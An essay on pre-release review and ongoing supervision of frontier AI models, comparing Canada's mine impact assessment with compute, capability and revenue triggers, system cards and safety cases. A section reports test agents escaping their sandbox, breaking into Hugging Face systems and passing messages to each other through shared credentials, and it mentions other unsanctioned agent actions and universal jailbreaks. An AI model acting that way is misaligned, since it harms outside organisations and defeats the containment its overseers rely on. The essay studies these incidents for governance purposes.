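# Reviewing frontier AI models before release, and deciding who supervises them

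## What advance review of an AI release means, and what supervision is

In an ex ante review, or advance review, someone other than the party proposing an activity examines its risks, costs and liabilities before it begins. Governments use advance review for mines, dams, nuclear reactors, aircraft and new drugs. A company that wants to dig a mine, for example, submits studies of how the mine will affect the surrounding land and water. Officials and members of the public examine the studies, and a minister or an agency decides whether the work may begin and on what terms.

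Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The company that trains a model (the developer) usually runs most of the tests and largely decides for itself when to release it, whether to selected partners or to the public. Someone has to keep watching the model after release, because users find new uses for it, its safeguards turn out to have flaws, and the developer keeps changing it. Can a review before release settle who will do this?

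Part of the difficulty is that people use "review" for anything from notifying a ministry about an upcoming model to requiring a licence that an agency may withhold. They also tend to assume that whoever reviews an activity will supervise it afterwards and be responsible for any damage. In older industries, these responsibilities often fall to different people.

### The six steps of a project review

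Suppose a company wants to open a copper mine beside a salmon river in Canada. The federal government reviews the designated projects that are most likely to do significant harm in areas of federal responsibility, such as fish habitat. *Impact Assessment and Permitting Process*, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's guide for companies and the public, describes what happens next.

The company applies by filing a description of the project. The Agency posts it on a public registry and invites comments, and the company must respond to a summary of the issues people raise. The Agency then decides whether the mine needs a full assessment, which it may not if a provincial process can deal with the same effects.

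If the assessment goes ahead, the Agency writes guidelines for this particular mine, listing the information it wants. The company then carries out the studies and writes an impact statement, which the Agency reviews. The Agency's *Process Overview* describes the same division of work. So the party with the most to gain from approval produces most of the evidence, though it doesn't choose the questions.

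Public comment is the third step, although the Agency collects comments from the start. It publishes a draft of its report and takes responses from Indigenous peoples, other governments, federal experts and anyone else who wants to comment. A review can also include public hearings, which the Agency's *Phase 3* lists among the reviewer's tasks. An independent panel may conduct the review instead of the Agency.

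The Minister of the Environment, rather than the Agency, then makes the decision or refers it to the cabinet. Whoever decides must first determine whether the mine is likely to cause significant harm in areas of federal responsibility, even after the company has done what it can to reduce that harm. If so, they must decide whether the benefits justify the harm in the public interest. The government allows itself no more than a year for all this, but the year starts only when the company has supplied its applications and studies.

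The fifth step is to attach binding conditions to the approval. For the copper mine, these might include a limit on metals in the water it discharges and a ban on blasting while the salmon spawn. Other federal departments issue their own permits.

The last step, follow-up, has no fixed end. The Agency and the permitting departments check that the company keeps to the conditions as it builds the mine. The Agency also tracks whether the original forecasts were right and whether the protective measures work. Breaking a condition violates federal law.

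On the day the mine is approved, everybody knows who will supervise it, but only partly because of the review. Canadian law had already given the Agency the job of monitoring, and the review adds a list of things to monitor and a plan showing which other departments have permits to enforce.

### Assessing, deciding, supervising and paying

The mine also illustrates four separate duties. The Agency assesses the project using the company's studies, the Minister or the cabinet decides whether to approve it, and the Agency and the permitting departments supervise it. The fourth duty is paying for damage. If the dam holding back the mine's waste failed in its tenth year and ruined the fishery downstream, the Minister would not be liable merely for having approved the mine. The fishermen would ordinarily seek compensation from the company or its insurer. If the company had gone bankrupt, they might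 bear the loss themselves or ask taxpayers to cover it. The Agency's guide covers compliance and enforcement at some length but does not assign anyone responsibility for paying for this damage.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion to act on what the information shows. His model is banking, where supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees of any rank, look at a new product before it goes on the market and require changes when a pattern worries them. Bennett argues that periodic inspections and standard reports are not enough in a complex, fast-moving industry, and that regulators have to follow individual companies continuously and come to know them well. Stationing an inspector inside the company, as at American nuclear plants, is one way to do this, but it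 does not define supervision.

This goes well beyond the follow-up at the mine, which largely compares the site with conditions and forecasts recorded before digging began. That comparison works because rivers and ore bodies change slowly. Wills wants supervision for AI because nobody can write the full list beforehand. He accepts that officials may use their discretion arbitrarily, that companies may not know how to comply, and that an industry that pays far better than the civil service may win over its supervisors. The supervisor's files would also attract hackers. GovAI's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, and where the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion. It counts frontier AI developers among those cases.

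A developer can currently hold nearly all of the first three duties at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company judged its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. OpenAI delayed parts of the work and strengthened the safeguards, then concluded under the same framework that the safeguards were good enough for release. It also planned to run the monitoring after release. The US government did some testing, but OpenAI's Greg Brockman declined to elaborate when Fortune (2026) pressed him on what this "standard testing process" consisted of.

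*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern in which different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them. It says that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. This seems right for outside evaluators but is less true of governments, since the US government in 2026 required Anthropic, another leading developer, to suspend access to one of its models.

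### How a model reaches its users

A mine has an opening day. A model comes out by degrees, and the degrees overlap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives a fairly full picture of one such release. (A system card is a developer's own report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.)

Anthropic saved "snapshots" of the model during training and tested several of them. Its staff were already using the model extensively in their own work before release. This period of internal use can be long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, is dated April 7, and the company had been using an early version internally since February 24, six weeks earlier. Anthropic had done its own review before that internal use began.

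Internal use matters when designing a review because some of the risk begins there. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that a faulty or compromised model used for AI research could introduce weaknesses into code or poison its successors' training data, and that outsiders can see little of this. Most writers count a model as internally deployed only while nobody outside the company can use it. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model the developer trusts with privileged work, such as training, evaluation or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. By that definition, internal use continues after release, and a review of the release alone would miss a good part of it.

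Testing happens at the same time. Anthropic did most of it in-house, and outside groups did the rest, including METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body. Testers don't always get the final model. Some of the biological weapons tests used an earlier version with its safeguards against harmful answers removed. Anthropic expected this version to be about as capable as the final one in the relevant respects, but didn't compare the two directly.

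Anthropic then released the same model in two forms. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners who defend important software. Fable 5, for everyone else, has the same weights (the numbers produced by training that define the model) plus filters. When a filter detects a request about, say, hacking or dangerous biology, Anthropic's apps pass the request to an older model. OpenAI also released Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers to follow within days, and only a small group of trusted testers had access to its strongest hacking abilities. Not every developer tells the public about such stages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found seven that did.

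The product also keeps changing. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5, Anthropic amended it to record a change in the behavior of filters meant to stop the model from helping rivals build frontier systems. In a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept blocking the riskiest hacking requests but allowed some searching for software vulnerabilities. Such changes can invalidate a review's findings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion that was accurate when reached may mislead within days or weeks. They want every finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

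### From notification to approval

Outside scrutiny of a release comes in five grades, and most confusion about "review" comes from mixing them up.

Notification, the lightest form, means that the developer tells an authority that a model exists or is on its way. With disclosure, the developer also gives information about the model to a regulator or the public, but this is still the developer's own account. For a model in internal use, Charnock and colleagues suggest that it could include such details as the model's scores on tests of AI research, how long it works without a person steering it, what safeguards surround it and roughly how many employees have access.

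Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. A developer can evaluate its own model, and an outsider can do it with or without special access. In an audit, as they define it, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and uses the evidence to give assurance that what the organisation has stated is accurate or that it meets a standard. For example, an evaluator might measure how well a model breaks into computers, while an auditor would also check whether the monitoring the company advertises is running and who signed off the release. The frontier audits they propose depend on deep access to confidential material and cover the whole company, because a model can do harm even when it is used only inside the company. They don't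 think auditors can yet reach the two highest of their four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

Approval differs in kind from all of these. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe a system of licences and certificates in which a company must demonstrate safety before it may put its product on the market. American aviation has one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for manufacturing copies of it. A nuclear plant needs a construction permit and then an operating licence. For AI, Mark and Scher consider three points at which a government could require approval: before training, before a developer publishes a model's weights, and before it lets customers use the model over the internet.

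An outside reviewer can block a release only if the developer needs its approval. Without that requirement, a damning audit may frighten off customers and insurers, and a bad test result may embarrass a board into delay, but the developer can still release the model. The difference is most visible when the evidence is unclear, because a developer that needs approval has to wait while the doubts last and can't release the model first and argue later.

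Published comparisons don't always distinguish between the grades of review. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance capacity, sensibly scores testing before deployment separately from control over deployment, but within control it has a single indicator for "approval, licensing or filing requirements". That indicator groups notification with approval, because a rule that only requires a developer to file a form is notification, however strictly the authorities enforce it.

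Supervision doesn't fit neatly on this scale. Wills would base it on a law that bars companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. The supervisor could then delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. It could therefore also refuse permission, but the permission would apply to the company and wouldn't have to be renewed from scratch for every model.

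The question became pressing in 2026 because OpenAI placed a model at its Critical level for the first time, and the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. The US government's main response that summer was Executive Order 14409, which offered developers a voluntary review before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as stopping short of formal licensing.

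## How a developer differs from a project proponent, and what starts a review

The company that wants to dig the copper mine is a project proponent, meaning it has applied to carry out one defined project. That project has a site, a design and neighbours, and Canada's procedure relies on all three. An AI developer has none of these in quite the same form, so it is harder to say what a reviewer should examine, and harder still when the review should start.

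### The mine and the model

The government that reviews a mine also governs the river the mine could ruin, but a developer trains a model in a few data centres and people then use it all over the world. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places, including the EU, that host no frontier developer and whose governments have to deal with models built elsewhere, by companies they can't license or tax. Inspecting local products has limited value, because training fixes what a model can do, every product built on the model inherits those abilities, and no single product reveals them all. A health regulator in Brazil could examine a medical chatbot thoroughly and never learn that the underlying model can find flaws in banking software.

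Schwab and colleagues report two views on whether one country's review could protect the rest. One is that a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and write fuller safety documents for Europe alone, since building the model was the expensive part. The other is that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, and that keeping a separate model for each market would cost more than giving everyone the safer one. The second view is convincing where the developer has to train the model differently, but less so for filters, which a developer can switch on in one country and off in another.

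The mine's design also stays the same once officials approve it, but developers keep changing a model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

The Agency can also list the people the mine might affect, including those who live or fish downstream and the Indigenous peoples with rights to the land, and write to them. Nobody could have drawn up such a list for the models OpenAI was testing in July 2026. Those models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A public notice about the tests would have given Hugging Face little reason to think it would be affected.

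A mine also needs its main approval only once, but developers release new models every few months. A review that took a year, the limit Canada sets itself, would often be unfinished when the model's successor came out. The reviewer can do less for each model, or approve the company and its methods and look at individual models only when something unusual turns up.

The last difference is how much people outside the company know. Canadian officials rely on the mining company's studies, but they have seen other copper mines, and so have universities and consultants. The newest AI model exists inside only one company. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out its frontier AI law, observes that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. The law therefore lets them design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the job of verifying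 their claims. This is a reasonable start, but an official who needs the company's help to understand the evidence will also struggle to notice what the company left out. Governments can narrow this gap in expertise by hiring their own testers, as Britain has done with UK AISI.

Developers are, however, easier to watch than mining companies in one respect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that frontier training needs enormous, expensive and visible data centres, full of chips from a very concentrated industry. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under export control has six to 59 manufacturers. A government could monitor frontier training by watching five to ten companies. Belfield's argument assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power,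 and he accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it.

### Four triggers

Canada's regulations list the kinds of project that may need a review, so a company can tell whether its mine is among them. Lawmakers have tried four criteria for AI: the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company, what the model can do, and how much someone has changed it.

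*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test for coverage is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are also useful for comparing possible triggers for a review.

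**Training compute** does well on the first two. Training a model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, and a developer has to reserve the chips in advance. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer must notify the EU within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. *Recital 112*, in the Act's preamble, justifies this on the grounds that training requires planning. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and counts both the original training and any later training by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, according to outside analysts, only a few models had passed California's threshold.

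Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing power, so a fixed computing threshold lets more capable models through every year. The EU's lawmakers expected this, and *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for adding tests of capability. The European Commission can change the threshold itself. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers there removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition, so state officials can only send recommendations to the legislature. Outsiders also have trouble verifying how much computing power a developer used, since they mostly have to estimate it or take the developer's word.

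**Company size** is the second test. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to a developer that has trained a model above the compute threshold and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The bill originally set the figure at $100 million, and lawmakers raised it to answer opponents. A fair argument for this trigger is that a large company can bear the cost of scrutiny and a small one may not. Belfield makes a similar point about computing power, arguing that anyone who can afford a frontier training run can afford the paperwork.

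An auditor can easily check revenue, but it gives a reviewer no information about the model. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company could release its first dangerous model while the law still treated it as small. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports the worry that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". Such a cliff would give a company just below the thresholds a reason to stay there. The legislature wrote in the bill that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need another law.

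**Measured capability** comes closest to what a reviewer wants to know. The EU uses it alongside compute. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, even if the model used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. *Annex XIII* of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. The US government's voluntary review also uses capability, with a classified threshold for hacking. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House hadn't published the framework it finished in August.

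Testing requires a working model, so the developer can't know before training whether the model will cross the threshold. By the time it knows, its staff may already be using the model. The result also depends on the testers, because a dangerous model can score below the threshold if they give it poor tools or unhelpful instructions.

**Substantial modification** is meant to deal with models that change after their first review. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but leaves large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Under the EU guidelines, by contrast, no amount of further training by the original developer creates a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). But the developer's duties still run from the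 start of training through every later change, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes.

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This looks like the weakest of the thresholds. Fine-tuning a model to ignore its safety training can take a tiny fraction of that compute, so someone could make a model much more dangerous while staying far below a third.

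These tests can treat the same model very differently. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. If a company released a model trained with that much compute today, the EU would presume that it poses a systemic risk, but SB 53 wouldn't count it as a frontier model, however rich the company was. GPT-4 is no longer especially capable, and a developer can contest the EU's presumption on those grounds, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

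Now suppose the developer trains the model further, using another 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so California's definition covers the model, but the EU still treats it as the same model. If another company had done the extra training, that company would have become the provider of a new model in the EU after about 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Compute is probably best used to trigger a review. A government can learn of a large training run early, then use capability tests to exempt harmless models from further review and to bring in efficient ones that fell below the compute threshold. The EU's law is closer to this than California's, although bringing in models below the threshold depends on officials finding out about models that nobody had to report.

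### When the activity begins

For a model, the activity could begin when training starts, when employees first use the model for work, when an outsider first gets access, or when the public does.

The EU has chosen the earliest of these. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the Commission as saying that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long first stage of training. In California the public report is due when the developer "deploys" the model. The law defines this as making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, and doesn't count giving it to outside evaluators.

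SB 53 also covers the earlier stage, when a developer uses a model internally. A large developer must explain how it reviews the risks before it decides to use a model extensively inside the company, and it must send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. But the developer conducts the review and makes the decision, and a quarterly summary may reach the state after employees have used the model for weeks. A state review at that point would not be an advance review, just as a review of a mine would not be if it started six weeks after digging began.

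In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use their models to build the next ones (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials would learn that the activity had begun, but disclosure wouldn't give them a say in whether it should.

### The break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which took many steps on their own to complete a task, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. It also tried to isolate them from the internet. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents began getting out on July 8 through an unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software.

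The agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them solve the test. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of its live systems, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21.

Much of this was the work of a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. A review triggered by a proposed release would never have covered the prototype. For Sol, it would mainly have covered the customer product, with safeguards that were absent from these tests. A compute trigger might have covered both models, but only if the law applied to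 training or internal use.

The warning signs went back two months. On May 8, during a training run, an agent tried to reach the internet through the same software service and failed. By May 26 others had succeeded, and one of OpenAI's teams saw some of what they were doing. A security alarm went off on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline, fixed several weaknesses and restarted the hacking tests on July 7, the day before the agents got out again.

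Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response. An outside supervisor might have misread them too, but nobody outside the company had the chance to assess them.

Even afterwards, OpenAI partly controlled what outsiders could see of the episode. The company brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which excluded the training runs in May and the alarm in June. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the episode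 from a company blog post, as Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three similar cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's misconfigured test environment and entered the live systems of real organisations without permission. Anthropic found the first three only by searching old records, which suggests that the monitoring at the time was inadequate.

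Government testers have had the same problem. Schwab and colleagues cite a UK AISI account of nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems or people. Officials can read a mine's impact statement without causing any damage, but an AI reviewer has to run the model to find out what it can do, and may cause the harm it is checking for. The reviewer's tests therefore need containment and supervision.

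### Reviewing a training run before it starts

If the danger begins before release, one answer is to review the training run. Belfield proposes introducing this review in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large planned runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe). The assessment would cover the model's expected abilities, the developer's security and its testing plans, and outside assessors would comment on it.

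Eventually a regulator might have to approve each training run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If the developer couldn't show that the risks were low enough, the run wouldn't go ahead. Governments could enforce this by letting only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield thinks the extra burden would be small, because companies already plan such expensive runs carefully.

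The obvious objection to review before training is that nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Belfield concedes that people often discover a model's abilities only after training, or even after release, which is why he would use computing power as the trigger. Engineers can calculate where the pieces of a failed rocket are likely to fall. An AI developer, by contrast, can forecast that a bigger run will produce a better model overall, but has much more trouble forecasting a particular skill, such as breaking out of a test environment. A regulator relying on such forecasts might approve every run, or refuse some on little more than a hunch.

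This is a good reason not to ask for a verdict on the model before training, but a much weaker reason not to review the precautions, which exist before the model does. At OpenAI, agents in separate runs shared credentials for the software service, which let them leave messages for one another. The service was also a possible route to the internet. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, although other employees had seen it. A reviewer could have asked about all of this in April. The reviewer probably wouldn't have found the unknown flaw in the software, but could have asked what would happen if the service failed.

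Approval before training could therefore cover containment, security and the conditions for stopping. Reviewers could assess the model's abilities once there is something to test. Belfield also wants independent evaluations throughout training, which would measure those abilities as they appear.

It would still be hard to decide which runs to review. In 2024, Belfield expected a few companies to each carry out one or two frontier runs a year. The first signs of trouble at OpenAI came during training experiments, from agents attempting fairly ordinary tasks, including filling in a spreadsheet. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter and which incidents to treat as minor. No agency could approve all of those decisions in advance, but it could approve the company's rules for making them. It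 would then need somebody inside or close to the company to check whether people followed the rules.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Most of the leading American models run on computers that the developer controls or rents. If a serious problem appears, the developer can tighten the filters, suspend certain customers or withdraw the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Outside researchers can study these open-weight models closely, and users don't depend on one company's prices or permission. But nobody can get the copies back. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with the result.

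Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that when a decision can't be reversed, control means being able to prevent it beforehand. That makes the case for a review with the power to refuse release strongest for open weights. A mistaken approval of a hosted model does harm until the developer corrects it, but a reviewer of open weights has to consider everything people might do to the model for as long as copies exist. Reviewers should test versions with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and versions trained further in dangerous subjects.

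Refusal does less good if people can already get a similar model elsewhere, and reviewers will often have to decide how much weight to give this. On a related point, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that the public can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's advice on weapons by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same advice.

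Neither California nor the EU exempts the most powerful open models. Publishing weights counts as deployment under SB 53 because it makes the model available for others to copy and modify. The EU excuses open-source developers from some duties, but CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that models classified as a systemic risk don't qualify. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to order a developer to take a model off the market, according to Gao. Such an order could end public access to a hosted model in Europe within hours, while for an open model it would stop the developer from distributing more copies.

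## What the developer submits and who tests the model

A review needs evidence. For the copper mine, the Agency decides what the company must study. AI developers mostly choose the questions as well as answering them, and the nearest thing to an impact statement is the system card. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers' use of these cards is uneven and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. (The EU's code of practice asks for a more standard document, the model report.)

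A useful submission would have five parts: tests of what the model can do, tests of its safeguards, a safety case connecting the results to a claim about harm, a release plan, and a plan for monitoring the model and withdrawing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers much of this, but its section on safeguards is a public summary of a longer internal report that OpenAI's leaders used in deciding to release the model. There are good reasons not to publish the internal report, since it contains details that could help attackers, but a reviewer who could refuse the release should see it.

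### What goes in the file

OpenAI tested whether Astra could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for such a person is practical laboratory work, especially knowing what to do when an experiment fails, so it gave the model four tests of that skill. For three of them, it set the threshold at roughly the score that only the top fifth of the experts in its comparison group reached. For the fourth, a multiple-choice test, the threshold was the score someone would get by choosing the experts' most common answer to each question.

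| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because Astra may refuse questions that it could answer correctly. In the multiple-choice test, it passes the threshold only if refusals count. With three of the four scores above the threshold, OpenAI treated the model as "High" risk, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. The company called this a precaution, which further laboratory studies might overturn. It also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative.

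Test scores are only a lower bound, since a poor set-up can hide an ability. UK AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test changed both their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. The hacking tests on Astra show how much the set-up may matter. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

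OpenAI's own experts gave Astra source code, research tools and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it broke into the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Based partly on these results, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical level. A reviewer who saw only Irregular's results might have rated Astra lower than OpenAI did.

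Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100% on a public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol.

The second part of the file covers safeguards. On a scale where 1 is perfectly safe, Astra scored 0.998 on the most dangerous biology requests and 0.970 on "dual-use" ones, which could serve either medicine or weapons. Sol had scored 0.943 and 0.911. OpenAI also ran automated attackers that tried to get past the model's refusals. It had kept some of these attackers out of training so that Astra couldn't have learned to resist them specifically. A good score may still not last as attacks improve. In February 2026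 UK AISI described an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many different requests. The method worked against the best-defended systems.

The release plan should explain who gets which version. For example, OpenAI's Astra has a setting called Daybreak Blue for people who defend computer systems. When users ask for a working demonstration that a software flaw can be exploited, Astra completes 2.4% of the requests under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. A reviewer who approved "Astra" without specifying the setting would be approving two very different products. Much of Daybreak Blue's safety depends on how well OpenAI checks who its customers are.

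Monitoring and withdrawal come last. Astra usually writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it acts. An automated monitor reads this reasoning and Astra's actions, and can pause or end a conversation. But the monitor doesn't approve each step in advance, so some damage may already have happened when it intervenes. OpenAI also promises certain customers that it won't keep their data, so it can't always explain afterwards why the monitor stopped a conversation.

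For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting danger thresholds before release and keeping the ability to restore an earlier version or shut the system down. Companies' published commitments are usually vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many policies said the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, without making clear who would decide. The scores cover only written policies, and some companies may do better in practice. A reviewer can still reasonably ask which named person can withdraw the model, what evidence would make them do it and how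 many hours it would take.

### A safety case for one claim

Test results need an argument to connect them to a conclusion. A safety case lays out that argument step by step, so that a reviewer can see which step to dispute. Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument. The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

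Take the claim that a model doesn't materially help a novice make a pathogen. For a weak model, the developer could simply show that it fails the biology tests. Astra's scores rule that out, so the argument has to depend on its safeguards. It might run as follows:

1. A novice trying to make a known pathogen would get stuck on the laboratory work and would need repeated advice about whatever had just gone wrong.
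2. Astra may know enough to give that advice.
3. OpenAI has trained it to refuse, and in tests it handles nearly all such requests safely.
4. Filters block some of the answers that get past this training, and OpenAI bans people who keep trying.
5. The advice that still gets through is too little to make a material difference to the novice's chance of success. *(This step rests on judgement.)*
6. Astra, with its safeguards on, therefore doesn't materially help a novice make a pathogen.

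The first step is OpenAI's working hypothesis, informed by outside experts. The company has measurements for the second and third steps. A reviewer could check the fourth by trying to get banned, but no test in the file measures the fifth.

Some rough arithmetic shows why the fifth step is difficult. Suppose the dual-use score of 0.970 means that 3% of requests get a harmful answer, and that attempts are independent. A novice who needed 20 harmful answers would have to make about 670 requests on average. If OpenAI bans people after 50 suspicious requests, the argument looks strong. But if the novice finds a jailbreak that works every time, 20 requests are enough, and the argument fails. The 20 and the 50 are invented, and a real reviewer would have to estimate both.

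The best evidence would come from a laboratory study in which some novices had the model's help and others didn't. Such a study is slow. The participants would also have to make something harmless, so someone would still have to judge how far the result applied to a dangerous pathogen.

Somebody also has to decide what "material" means. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000, a developer could call the change negligible, while a health minister might point out that the risk had doubled. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. It would be better for the reviewer to set this limit before seeing the results, since the developer has an interest in setting it just above them.

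### Who does the testing

Four kinds of tester could supply the evidence, and they differ in more than who pays them.

| Tester | Access | Time | Payment | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything, including training records | As long as it is willing to delay | Pays its own staff | Decides for itself |
| Outside evaluator | Usually the model and selected information | Often short; three days for one test of Astra | May come from the developer | Depends on the contract |
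| Embedded evaluator | Could include internal systems and staff | Could be continuous | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Government body | What the developer agrees to share, unless a law requires more | Often limited by the release date | Taxpayers | Usually its own decision, apart from secrets |

A developer can make ordinary mistakes even with full access to its model. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the card to stress that finding no failures in its behavioural tests didn't prove the model was reliable in other situations. Two weeks later, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the test incorrectly. An outside reviewer might have caught both problems before the release.

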